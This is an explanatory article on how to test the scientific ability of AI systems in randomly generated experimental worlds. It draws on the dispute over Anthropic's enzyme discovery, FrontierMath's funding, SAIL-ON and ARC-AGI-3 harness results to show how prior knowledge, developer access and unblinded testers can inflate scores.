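# Testing scientific ability in experimental worlds that neither testers nor subjects know

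## Why a test of discovery must rule out prior knowledge

A test of scientific ability measures how well a person or an artificial intelligence (AI) system can find out something new to them, whereas an ordinary science examination measures how much a candidate has learned of what others found out. A teacher can more easily tell discovery from recall in a human student, because the teacher knows roughly what the student has read. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from an enormous body of text whose contents no outsider can list. When such a model gives a correct law of nature, it may have worked the law out from evidence or learned it from that text. One way to tell is to have the system experiment in an invented environment whose laws appear in no text and are unknown even to the people running the test.

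### The enzyme dispute of September 2026

A recent dispute among biologists shows how hard it is to settle afterwards whether a discovery drew on prior knowledge. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, presented the first result of its new biology laboratory. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026), Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The enzymes are reverse transcriptases, which read an RNA molecule and make the matching DNA. They occur in jumbo phages, very large viruses that infect bacteria. The gene for the enzyme sits beside a long row of repeated DNA segments and a gene for a second protein, whose function is unknown. Anthropic named the family array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ARTs. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned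 into a gene-editing tool, but nobody has shown that ARTs edit anything.

*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes how AI agents searched a catalogue of 1.9 billion protein clusters. Their instruction was to look for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. About 950 agents, each a copy of Claude that planned and carried out its own steps, spent 21 hours on the task, picked out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed these down to 20. One agent noticed the repeats and filed a report for human review. Human scientists carried out all the laboratory experiments, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

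Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years, under the nickname "jumbotrons". The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, gives the fullest account of his side. Mestre first came across the enzymes in 2022, and a 2023 patent filing on which he is a co-inventor includes them. His group had not yet published its findings, but it had used Claude regularly for three years, and Mestre had shared with Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript on the jumbotrons. The group had also told Claude what it found when it analysed a 2022 infection experiment, from which Claude's agents later drew supporting evidence. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone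 Institutes, said that many people in the field knew about these systems.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the ART system, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its molecular biologists had no access to them. As NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* noted, no established evidence contradicts this, and Mestre does not claim to have any. He offered two explanations to CNN, whose report Scripps News carried, and finds the less sinister one more plausible, which is that the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous" suggests. In an interview with the Anadolu news agency, published on 16 October in Sabah's *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası* (2026), he said that the task was narrow and that experts had computed the dataset beforehand, so Claude was working in an area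 that people had already defined for it. He added that Claude had access to parts of his Google Drive and his Slack messages, and that he still could not say whether this had influenced the result.

Part of the answer was already public. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points out that a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* had described one such enzyme in a jumbo phage, together with the non-coding region next to it. Anthropic accepts that earlier studies had identified the enzyme. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, the company says Claude appears to have been the first to recognise the repeats and the extra protein as features of one system. Mestre says his group had done so more than a year earlier.

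The best evidence on Anthropic's side is the record of the agents' sessions. Yoon and colleagues report that Claude found the family by examining the DNA directly and remarking on its unusual repeats, and they trace this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. So the agent probably did see the pattern in the data. But this doesn't show whether something it had read made the pattern look worth reporting, since a model that had already read a description of jumbotrons would also have had to read the sequence, and would presumably have shown the same signals. Mestre doubts that the agents could have found something so rare so quickly, but that argument is not strong either, because 950 agents over 21 hours come to as much as 20,000 hours of work. Outsiders can't determine much more, because they have no access to the training data and Anthropic's report did not give the exact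 prompts.

### What scientific ability means here

Even a complete record would not settle what the agents had to do to deserve the credit. In a test, scientific ability means being able to form hypotheses about an unfamiliar setting, choose experiments that can tell those hypotheses apart, revise them when the results contradict them, and state a law that predicts new cases. The last requirement is a check on the others, because it is much harder to predict an untried case correctly by accident than to invent an explanation that fits the observations already made.

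The ART work covers part of this. The agents picked an anomaly out of existing records, which led to the hypothesis that the enzyme works with the RNA molecules that the repeats produce. They also fetched older data relevant to the hypothesis, which involved choosing evidence but not designing an experiment. Nobody knows what ARTs do, so there is no law yet for predicting how an unexamined one will behave. Gustavo Sudre, a researcher at King's College London, nonetheless told CNN that he saw a real shift in the work, because the agents had to judge for themselves what was interesting. That is a fair point about forming hypotheses, but prior knowledge helps most at that step.

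### Where else a right answer can come from

The *subject* is the AI system or person whose ability is being tested. The *developer* builds, trains or adapts the subject, including the software through which it acts, and the *tester* gives it the test. A subject can give the right answer without discovering it if the answer was in its training data, if the developer's design contained it, or if the tester gave it away.

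Training data is the most obvious source of prior knowledge, and the ART case shows how much it can include. It includes the 2021 paper and possibly the patent filing, since patent offices normally publish applications 18 months after the first filing. The filing probably covers only the enzymes, because Mestre dates the discovery of the repeats to much later. Drafts, talks and conversations are harder to trace. The subject also doesn't need to recall a text word for word. A vague memory that jumbo phages carry unusual reverse transcriptases would be enough for it to look in the right place.

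Prior knowledge can also enter a test less obviously, through the developer's design, as happened with an old program called BACON. Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues, who describe it in *Scientific Discovery* (1987), gave BACON a table with each planet's distance from the sun, D, and its orbital period, P. The program followed two simple rules. If two quantities rose together, it computed their ratio, and if one rose while the other fell, it computed their product. D and P rise together, so it computed D/P. That ratio falls as D rises, so it multiplied D/P by D and got D²/P. That rises while D/P falls, so it multiplied those two and got D³/P², which is the same for every planet. This is Kepler's third law. David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter objected in 1992 that the programmers had given BACON exactly the two columns that mattered, when finding out which quantities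 matter was a large part of Kepler's work. The developers could draw on their knowledge of Kepler's law when choosing those columns, even though the program itself had no record of it.

A tester can also contribute to the subject's success through the wording of a question, the choice of data, or the decision to stop when the subject says something promising. The Irish Times reports that Anthropic's scientists gave the agents five example enzymes and that people reviewed the output. This help is acceptable in research, where the aim is to find the answer as quickly as possible, but in a test it means that some of the success belongs to the tester. Because Anthropic both developed and tested the agents, outsiders cannot tell how much of it does.

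*Prior knowledge* here means what the subject knew, or what its developer built in, before its first experiment. It doesn't include hints from the tester, which come later and need separate precautions.

### Three remedies

A tester can remove the relevant knowledge from the subject, ask about findings newer than its training, or invent a world where that knowledge is useless. Each method prevents a different way of relying on prior knowledge.

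| Remedy | Training data | Developer's design | Tester's hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the knowledge away | Closed, if no later text slips in | Open: the developer knows the answer | Open: the tester knows it too |
| Use new findings | Closed for published text only | Mostly closed for the finding itself | Open: whoever writes the question knows the result |
| Invent a world | Closed for the particular law | Closed only if the developer cannot foresee the kind of world | Closed only if the tester does not know the law |

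One way to rule out prior knowledge is to withhold the discovery from the AI system being tested. *The Einstein Test* (2025), by David Benrimoh, Nace Mikus and Ariel Rosenfeld, proposes giving a system only the data available before a great insight and asking whether it can reach that insight or a formally equivalent one. For general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, a developer might train a model on nothing written after 1911. Xiaoxin Yin's *"Turing Tests" for an AI Scientist* (2024) applies the same idea to seven problems, giving the agent data or an interactive library for each and withholding any human writing that might contain the answer. In four of them, the agent must infer from observations of the sky that the planets circle the sun, find the laws of motion in a simulated environment, derive the equation of a vibrating string, and recover Maxwell's equations from simulations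 of electricity and magnetism. The other three are inventions in mathematics and computing: numerical methods for solving differential equations, Huffman coding (a way to compress data) and efficient sorting.

Past discoveries are real targets of undoubted importance, but testing a model on them requires training a new one. A modern model cannot reliably unlearn relativity, so somebody must train another from scratch on older text. There is much less of that text, so a failure might mean only that the model had too little to learn from. A success would also be open to doubt, because a single later preface or wrongly dated scan in the training text can reveal the answer. Either way, the result concerns a method of building AI systems, and a laboratory learns little from it about the model it actually uses.

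Hindsight is harder to eliminate. By 1911, astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts, but this was one puzzle among many. A tester who lists it first, knowing what it led to, has shown the subject where to look. Yin's separate library for each problem has a similar weakness, because an agent given a library about strings already knows to study strings and which of their properties it can measure.

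Asking about findings published after the subject's training uses real science and does not require a weakened subject. But a finding exists in drafts, patents and conversations before it is published, and Mestre's complaint is about that period. The questions also cannot test discovery in newer models that have trained on the answers.

If the law of an invented world was drawn at random last week, no training text contains it. The tester can therefore use the current model unchanged, and can make a new world when the old one can no longer be used. The subject keeps its general knowledge of how to investigate things, which is appropriate because a scientist entering a new field keeps that too. One weakness is that a developer who knows what sort of worlds to expect can prepare the subject for them, so the law must be new to the developer as well. François Chollet calls this problem "developer-aware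 generalization". Another weakness is that success in an invented world may not carry over to a real laboratory, where recent findings make a better test.

### Invented worlds in psychology

Psychologists used this third remedy on people long before anyone needed it for machines. In *On the Failure to Eliminate Hypotheses in a Conceptual Task* (1960), Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a rule he had in mind. They could propose other sets of three numbers, hear whether each set obeyed the rule, and announce the rule when they felt sure of it. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Many students tried sets such as 8, 10, 12, heard "yes" each time, and announced that the numbers must go up by two. Only six of the 29 got the rule right without first announcing a wrong one. The others had mostly tested sets that could not have shown their guess to be wrong.

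A guessing game about numbers lets subjects use school arithmetic, and it is not much like research. Clifford Mynatt, Michael Doherty and Ryan Tweney therefore built something closer to a small physics laboratory for *Confirmation Bias in a Simulated Research Environment* (1977). Their subjects watched particles move across a computer screen among shapes of different form and brightness. Whether a shape stopped the particles depended on its brightness. School physics contains no such law, so it could not help the subjects. They first wrote down a hypothesis and then chose between paired screens, one that would probably confirm it and one that let them test an alternative. They strongly preferred confirmation, but they generally gave up the hypothesis when a result plainly contradicted it. A test that recorded only the final answer would not have shown that subjects chose experiments badly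 but revised their hypotheses well.

In both experiments, the experimenters knew the law and the subjects did not. That was reasonable when the subjects were students who came in for an hour. It is less safe when the subject is a product that the tester may have sold or may hope to sell.

### World, generator and harness

The screen used by Mynatt, Doherty and Tweney is a *world* in the sense this topic requires, a single experimental environment with fixed hidden laws that the subject can investigate. The laws must stay fixed because a change halfway through would make the earlier experiments worthless as evidence.

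A *generator* is a program that produces worlds by choosing laws at random from a defined range. Suppose that it picks one property of the shapes (colour, size, brightness or texture), one effect on the particles (they stop, speed up or turn aside) and one of ten distances at which the effect begins. That makes 4 × 3 × 10 = 120 possible worlds. If nobody looks at the program's choice, the tester does not know the law either and cannot hint at it. However, a person, the *test designer*, still chooses the range, and a developer who learned it could give the subject all 120 laws. The subject could then look like a brilliant experimenter mostly by eliminating laws from the list. Seven well-chosen experiments with two possible outcomes each could be enough to find the right law, since seven such outcomes can distinguish 128 cases.

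A *harness* is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. A language model by itself only produces text. To work in the particle world, it needs a program that turns its words into a shot across the screen, reports where the particle went, and saves the results for the model to consult later. Yoon and colleagues put Claude in a harness of this kind, so the model and the harness searched the databases together. Any test of a model in a harness likewise tests both. If the harness also contains the instruction "change one property at a time and repeat any surprising result", the developer has supplied part of the scientific method and deserves some of the credit for a good score.

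## Separating the people who design the test from those who build the subject

How much of a system's score is due to its developer depends on what the developer knew about the test. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) bases its account of how to judge AI systems on this point. It distinguishes *system-centric generalization*, a system's ability to handle situations it has not encountered, from *developer-aware generalization*, its ability to handle situations that neither it nor its developer has encountered.

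Suppose an engineer studies a puzzle from an intelligence test and writes a program to solve puzzles of that type. The program then solves puzzles it has never processed before. It generalizes by the system-centric measure, but not by the developer-aware measure, because the engineer had already seen the task. In Chollet's words, "the only intelligence at work here is the engineer's". This happened in the 1960s, when a program called ANALOGY solved the geometric analogies found in human intelligence tests.

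A learning system has the same problem, because training data can replace the engineer's rules. Chollet describes a program that stores every situation it has seen, together with the right action, and responds to a new situation by looking up the most similar one. Given unlimited examples of a video game, it could play that game very well despite having almost no ability to generalize. We can therefore infer little about ability from a high score until we know how much preparation went into it. A tester can't measure everything that a developer has put into a modern model, but can choose tasks for which the developer could not have prepared, so that any success can be credited to the model itself.

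This is also why the developer must not have the generator. Chollet criticises two video-game tests because developers could run the programs that produced the levels and make unlimited practice material. He recommends avoiding tasks for which anyone can produce new data at will. A generator that only the test designers hold avoids this problem, because testers can get fresh worlds without giving developers a way to practise, even though his recommendation seems to rule out generators altogether.

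### The trap of developers' experience

Secrecy protects a task only until the first test. *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (Xu and Ren, 2022) describes how developers run their agent on a problem that was new to everyone, find out where it went wrong, and correct it. In doing so they study the problem themselves, and their corrections contain part of the solution, so the agent's next score is partly due to their work. Xu and Ren call this "the trap of developers' experience". Developers can fall into it through ordinary debugging, without cheating. Hiding the problem forever would avoid the trap, but Xu and Ren argue that a problem developers may never examine is almost useless for advancing research.

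Their way out is an artificial world that a program generates afresh for each test. Developers may examine everything about a world afterwards, because the next one will be different. Such a world should meet four criteria:

- *Independence*: what developers know about the actual world need not be true in the artificial one.
- *Similarity*: the process that generates the artificial world resembles the one that produced the actual world.
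- *Openness*: some causes and effects change over time, and new problems keep arising.
- *Asymmetry*: generating a world is easy, but working backwards to its parameters or structure is hard or even impossible.

Xu and Ren left the implementation for later, so there are no results to judge the criteria by. They do sketch a design in which positive and negative entities move in space and each pair interacts according to an equation with random coefficients.

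Knowledge of real facts is little help in a world whose laws are independent of real ones. Knowing how gravity weakens with distance won't help an agent if attraction in its world follows some other equation. But developers also learn about the artificial worlds. A developer who had examined a dozen of them would know that every pair of entities obeys an equation of the same form, and could build an agent that only estimates the coefficients. The agent would do well in each new world, but the developer would have done the hard part, which is finding the form of the equation.

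Xu and Ren foresee this, but argue that it is harmless if artificial worlds arise in the way the actual world did, because an agent that knows how worlds arise can still adapt to the actual one. This is true only if the generator resembles reality in the respects that matter, which nobody has shown. An agent that estimates coefficients would be of little use to a biologist faced with an unknown enzyme. Xu and Ren also suggest choosing the form of the equation at random, which would widen the range of possible laws, but developers could learn the wider range too.

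Openness stops a developer from reusing an old solution. In a test of discovery, however, the laws have to stay fixed while the subject experiments, so the designers must create a new world for each run. Asymmetry needs more care, because if nobody can work back from observations to laws, no subject can discover them and the test measures nothing. The designers need a world whose laws can be discovered through well-chosen experiments but not through shortcuts.

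The four criteria thus protect individual worlds much better than they protect the range from which the worlds come. Suppose the testers release 20 used worlds from the earlier generator, which combines four properties, three effects and ten distances into 120 worlds. The chance that a particular property appears in none of them is (3/4)²⁰, or about 0.3%, so the developers will almost certainly learn all four. A particular distance is missing with probability (9/10)²⁰, or 12%, so on average they will see nearly nine of the ten. So they will learn almost the entire range from at most a sixth of the worlds. A wider range would only take them longer to learn. The people who choose the range therefore have to be independent of the developers and replace it from time to time.

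### How SAIL-ON divided the work

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, set up a programme along these lines. Its call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), criticised existing research because the people who developed a solution also created the novelty that tested it. The programme defined novelty as any situation that violates an agent's assumptions about the world. A working group later sorted novelty into eight levels, which *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) lists.

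DARPA planned for some contractors to write novelty generators, others to build agents, and a government team to verify the results independently. Each agent would face several domains, such as different games, so a trick that worked in only one would gain little. The generator teams had to make novelties that neither the agents nor their developers could easily predict. But DARPA also told the generator teams to give the agent teams their software, with documentation and technical support, for use in evaluation. A developer with that software could have made as many practice examples as they wanted, which is the fault Chollet found in the video-game tests.

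The evaluation that used the board game Monopoly avoided this. Kejriwal and Thomas (2025), who organised it at the University of Southern California, describe it in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*. They published one generator as an example and kept secret the one they used in evaluations. An outside team's agent played a series of games against three standard players. The first games followed the ordinary rules. Then, at a point unknown to the agent's developers, something in the game changed permanently. For instance, the game might use more than two dice, or Boardwalk, an expensive property, might become the only one of its colour, so that its owner could build on it without first buying its neighbour. The agent had to signal that it had noticed a change and go on winning.

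Before each formal evaluation, the evaluators held a trial period to check that the agent ran without crashing, since a software fault could have looked like a failure to adapt. They had about 45 to 50 novelties and occasionally released a few used ones so that teams could learn from them before the next evaluation on the remainder. Each release noticeably reduced the number left for testing. Kejriwal and Thomas admit that the evaluators also relied on developers' good faith not to exploit accidental clues in the software. An unfamiliar label that appears in the game's data when a rule changes would be one such clue.

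Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021) report their agent's results in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*. DARPA funded the evaluator separately from the competing teams, and the evaluator did not tell them which novelties it would use. Each trial lasted 100 games. A detection counted only if the agent had raised no false alarm before the novelty appeared.

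| Change to the game | Win rate | Best competitor's win rate | Changes detected | Best competitor's detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 63.6% | – | – |
| New kind of object or action, easy | 71.1% | 58.4% | 40% | 20% |
| New kind of object or action, medium | 64.9% | 61.9% | 47% | 20% |
| New kind of object or action, hard | 28.9% | 43.2% | 48% | 24% |
| Changed attribute (such as rent), easy | 70.5% | 62.3% | 90% | 80% |
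| Changed attribute, medium | 94.4% | 68.5% | 90% | 90% |
| Changed attribute, hard | 61.5% | 46.2% | 75% | 20% |
| Changed layout or colour groups, easy | 75.0% | 58.4% | 52% | 3% |
| Changed layout or colour groups, medium | 78.1% | 50.9% | 32% | 13% |
| Changed layout or colour groups, hard | 81.6% | 67.7% | 32% | 20% |

The agent had the best win rate in every category except hard new objects and actions, where it won 28.9% of games, little more than the 25% that each of four equally good players would win. It noticed almost half of these changes, so failure to notice them cannot fully explain the low win rate.

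The agent judged each move by looking one step ahead, using a formula that contained rents, dice probabilities, the size of each colour group and similar quantities. When it noticed that one of these had changed, it updated the formula. Its developers had included methods for recognising extra dice, dice with extra sides and biased dice. This approach works well if a change affects a quantity the developers had included, but the formula may have no place for a new kind of action. The developers did not know the particular changes, but they knew that the game was Monopoly and roughly what sorts of change to expect. Some of the agent's success was probably due to their foresight, but we can't tell from the scores how much.

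### Why the testers should not know the laws either

Kejriwal and Thomas call this kind of arrangement "double-blind" because the people who build the agents are independent of those who change the game. The term is stricter in medicine, where neither the patients nor the doctors who treat and assess them know who is receiving the drug and who is receiving a placebo. By that standard the Monopoly evaluation was only single-blind, since the evaluators knew the novelties. This probably mattered little, because software counted the wins. It would matter much more in a test where people write the instructions, deal with problems during the run, and decide whether a law stated in words is correct.

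Clinical trials blind doctors because people who expect a result can help to produce it without meaning to. In the best-known demonstration, in Berlin in 1907, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst investigated Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to answer sums by tapping a hoof. Hans was in fact watching the questioner, whose posture changed slightly when the taps reached the right number. When the questioner did not know the answer, Hans usually got it wrong.

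A tester who knows how the world works can help a language model without meaning to. The model reads every word the tester writes, even though it cannot see the tester's posture. In the world where a shape's brightness decides whether it stops particles, the tester may describe the shapes as "light or dark, round or square", putting the decisive property first. The tester may also be more willing to correct a typing error in the subject's command if the experiment looks promising. The same knowledge could affect whether the tester repeats a run that crashed.

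Knowing the law can also bias grading. Suppose that shapes above a certain brightness stop particles, and the subject writes that "brightness affects the particles". A grader who has watched the subject struggle towards the law may assume that the subject meant to include the threshold. Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues measured a similar bias in medicine in 2012, when they reviewed clinical trials in which both blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same kind of outcome. The unblinded assessors exaggerated the effect of the treatment, expressed as an odds ratio, by 36% on average. Those outcomes were subjective, and so is grading a law stated in words. Unblinded graders in tests of AI probably err in the same direction, though the 36% figure does not carry over to them.

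A tester who doesn't know the law cannot give it away in any of these ways. But such a tester may also fail to notice that a world is faulty, for example because a programming error makes the law impossible to discover. Somebody else, or a program, has to check the worlds before the run.

### Who may know what

The people involved therefore need different information at different times. The grader is whoever compares the subject's answer with the hidden law.

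| Role | Form of the test, with practice worlds | Range of possible laws | Law of the world in use | Whose run it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes | Only once the designers have stopped using it | Only once the testers have stopped using the world | Yes |
| Test designer | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Tester | Yes | No | No | Yes, in order to operate the subject |
| Grader | Yes | Only what the law itself reveals | Yes, after the subject's final answer | No |

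Test designers won't know which law a world follows if the generator picks it at random and keeps it sealed. They still know the range of possible laws, so they should not advise developers, and they should not answer testers' questions during a run unless every subject receives the same answer. An AI model that helps write the worlds also counts as a designer, so neither it nor a closely related model should be the subject.

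A small research group can combine some roles. A designer may grade if someone first removes the subjects' names from the answers. The tester should not grade, because the tester has seen how each subject worked, and the developer should not take any of the other three roles. Written rules help keep the roles separate, but the separation also depends on who pays and who owns the material, as the history of a well-known mathematics test shows.

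### OpenAI and FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about a quarter of them, while no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had funded the collection. Its contract had prevented it from saying so sooner, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions, and had agreed only verbally not to train on them.

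In January 2025 Epoch admitted that it should have been more open, and published a fuller account of the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch was preparing a set of 50 for which it would give OpenAI the questions but not the solutions. Later in 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, a group of 50 still harder problems, and withheld 20 of them from OpenAI completely.

No evidence has emerged that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. But a promise not to train on problems still allows other uses. A company could choose between two versions of a model by comparing their FrontierMath scores, or read the solutions to find out what sort of mistake its model makes. Either would let the developers' experience with the test shape the model. OpenAI had also run the December test itself, so it was funder, owner, developer and tester at once, and outsiders had no way to check its claim.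 When Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025, the model got about 10%. That doesn't show that the December figure was false, because both the model and the set of problems had changed.

Epoch's withholding of solutions stops a model from memorising them, but a developer who has the questions can still pay mathematicians to solve them. Withholding the questions too is much safer, and it lets testers compare a model's results on problems that its developer owns with its results on equally hard ones that it has never seen. If the model does far better on the first set, access has probably helped. Keeping a test from the developer is easier with invented worlds, because a generator can produce new ones with little effort after the contract is signed. A developer could then pay for a test without receiving any of it, as long as these terms are in the contract and everyone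 involved can read it.

### GPT-6 Astra and its two harnesses

A large difference between two scores can also make people suspect prior knowledge when the cause is something else. ARC-AGI-3, by the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small games whose rules the player has to discover by playing. The score compares how many actions the player and humans need, and gives more weight to later levels. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, divides them into three sets. Anyone can play the public games, which deliberately leave out some of the mechanics in the others. ARC Prize uses a semi-private set to test models that run on their developers' own computers, which carries a small risk that the games leak, and a fully private set for its competition.

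ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 the model scored 62.7% on the semi-private set in the Standard harness, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, at a cost of $19,000. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses the provider's own way of managing a long conversation, which preserves the model's earlier reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the conversation when it grows too long.

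Many people then compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW, a technology news site, had made this comparison itself, but its article *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol was tested in the Standard harness, so the comparison mixed two tests. In that harness, Astra scored 62.7%. The article adds that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. OpenAI's launch announcement quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark", but the quote does not mention the harness.

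The gap between Astra's near-perfect score and its score in the Standard harness is no evidence that it already knew the games. The same model played games from the same set in both harnesses. If it had known the solutions from training, it would have had much less need to remember earlier events in a game, and it should have done well in the Standard harness too. Neither preserving a model's reasoning nor condensing a conversation adds knowledge of a particular game. The gap doesn't rule out prior knowledge either, since such knowledge could have contributed to both scores. Finding out would take a separate check.

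Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, tested how the harness affects another model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, by running it on four ARC-AGI-3 games and changing the harness one part at a time. In a close copy of the Standard harness, which deletes the oldest part of the record when the record grows too long, the average score was 9.2. When the harness instead replaced the old part with a summary written by the model, the score rose to 63.1. When he kept the summary but removed the sentence that invites the model to keep notes, the score fell by about 27 points, to 36.3. The Provider Adapter, which has no such sentence but does return the model's earlier reasoning to it, reached 71.8.

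These figures are rough because each version had only one counted run on each game, and two runs of one version on the same game scored 58 and 18. Lencevicius also chose games in which the published gap was large. He discloses that a run with summaries but no notes ended in an error after scoring 71.4. He changed the technical limit that had caused the error and ran the game again, and the new run scored 18.1. Using the second score instead of the first raised the share of the gap attributed to the return of earlier reasoning from 35% to 57%. He had a sound technical reason to repeat the run, but he had already seen how far the first one had got, and someone who hadn't would have been a better judge of whether to repeat it.

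Lencevicius found a much clearer effect in a simpler experiment with a small OpenAI model. The model saw a fact early in an episode and needed it later. With the full record, it answered correctly in all 200 episodes. When the harness had deleted the fact and the model could not look it up again, it answered correctly in only 15 of 200, about as often as guessing would. When it could look the fact up again, it did so and was right every time. In a world with fixed laws, a subject can usually repeat a forgotten experiment. But if the number of experiments is limited, repeating them leaves fewer for new questions, so a weak harness can make a good experimenter look poor.

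The harness is therefore part of the subject, whoever wrote it, and testers should report every score with the names of both the model and its harness. Testers who want to compare models can run them all in the same harness. To find the most a model can do, they should use the harness its developer recommends. In either case, the harness must be finished before anyone draws the worlds. Otherwise, a developer who had seen that brightness mattered could add an instruction to test brightness first, and the harness really would contain prior knowledge.

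### What separation costs

Astra's lower score also supports an objection to keeping the roles apart. Testers who don't know a subject well may use it badly, and then report their own mistakes as its limits. The developer knows which settings work, how much memory the model needs and what its error messages mean. The objection is correct, but developers can meet it by giving testers more help before the test, which doesn't require knowing the laws of the test worlds. They can supply the harness and settings, write instructions, and watch a trial on practice worlds, much as SAIL-ON's evaluators made sure that agents ran properly. During the test, they can fix a technical fault if the tester shows them only the error message. A run that fails for technical reasons should count as incomplete, under rules that everyone agreed on before it began.

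Another objection is that separation prevents developers from seeing exactly where their system failed, which is how they learn most. Secret tests do slow developers down. ARC-AGI-2 had roughly ten public tasks for every private one, while in its successor, ARC-AGI-3, the private games outnumber the public ones. Developers now have fewer examples to learn from, but the test is harder to prepare for.

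The builders can still learn a good deal from public examples. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a puzzle-solving system whose final settings came from work on 120 public tasks. It solved 76.1% of those and 72.9% of the hidden ones. With 120 tasks, chance commonly moves a score by about four points, so the difference is too small to show that the system had become dependent on the public tasks. But the two sets were meant to be alike, and success on hidden tasks of a familiar kind is weak evidence of success on an unfamiliar kind. The same system scored 94.5% on hidden tasks from the first ARC-AGI, which had played no part in its design. Those tasks were also similar in kind, however, and the commercial models inside the system might have been trained on published examples from that older test.

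Test designers can answer much of this objection by preparing several ranges of possible laws. Developers receive one range in full, with its generator, and can practise on it freely. The testers score the subject on worlds from another range and, once the scores are final, publish those worlds and the complete record of each run. Developers can then study every failure, though a few months late. That range becomes practice material, and the next test needs a new one. Maintaining the test therefore takes a lot of work, because people have to devise each new range, although a computer can draw a thousand worlds from it in seconds.

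## Deciding what must be new and what may be known

Anyone who devises a new range of laws must decide which parts of each world the subject may already understand and which it must discover. Not everything can be new, because nobody can learn without some starting assumptions.

### Why a test cannot remove all prior knowledge

Suppose every shape in a world is round or square, large or small, light or dark, and smooth or rough. That makes 2⁴ = 16 kinds of shape, and each kind either stops particles or lets them through. A law states what each kind does, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible laws. A subject that assumes nothing and treats all these laws as equally likely tests 15 of the 16 kinds. Every dark kind it tests stops particles, and every light kind lets them through. Two laws still fit these results, and they disagree about the remaining kind. The subject has no reason to prefer either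 law, so it can only guess the result of the last experiment.

A subject that assumes only one property matters does much better. It has eight laws to consider, since there are four properties and either value of each could be the one that stops particles. Three well-chosen experiments are enough to tell these laws apart. The subject can then predict shapes it has never tested, but only because of an assumption that didn't come from the experiments. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell made this argument in 1980, in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. In the 1990s David Wolpert proved more generally that every method of learning predicts unseen cases equally well when averaged over all possible laws, which is one of the "no free lunch" theorems.

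A test also needs worlds with some regularity, of roughly the sort that its subjects are inclined to look for. If the generator decided each of the 16 outcomes by tossing a coin, the chance that a single property explained them all would be 8 in 65,536, and no other assumption would help much. For most such worlds, the shortest full description would be a list of the 16 results.

So before they write any laws, the designers should make two lists, one of what the subject may already know and one of what it must discover. In the particle world, the subject may bring language, arithmetic, the habit of changing one property while keeping the others the same, and the expectation that the same experiment will give the same result. It must discover which property matters, what it does to the particles, and at what value the effect begins. The instructions should not teach the subject to change one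 property at a time, even though it may already know how, because using that skill is part of what the test measures.

Problems arise from anything the designers list neither as new nor as known. In most computer graphics, for example, the vertical coordinate increases towards the bottom of the screen. A subject that assumes the opposite may misread every result, and its failure would reveal little about its scientific ability. The tester should tell every subject which way the axis runs.

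### A ladder of novelty

The second list can be more or less demanding. The table below shows six steps, using the example of two bodies that attract each other. In reality, the force between them is F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

| What is new | Example | What the subject must find out |
|---|---|---|
| Constants | The pull is three times as strong as in reality | A number |
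| Formula | The pull weakens with r^1.5 instead of r² | How familiar quantities combine |
| Relevant variables | The pull also depends on the bodies' colour | Which quantities to measure |
| Hidden entities | An invisible third body also pulls | That something unseen exists, and where |
| Laws that change over time | The pull becomes a push every ten seconds | When the same experiment gives a different result |
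| Kinds of object | There are no bodies, only "threads" that have no position and affect one another in the order in which they formed | What counts as one object, and what can be measured about it |

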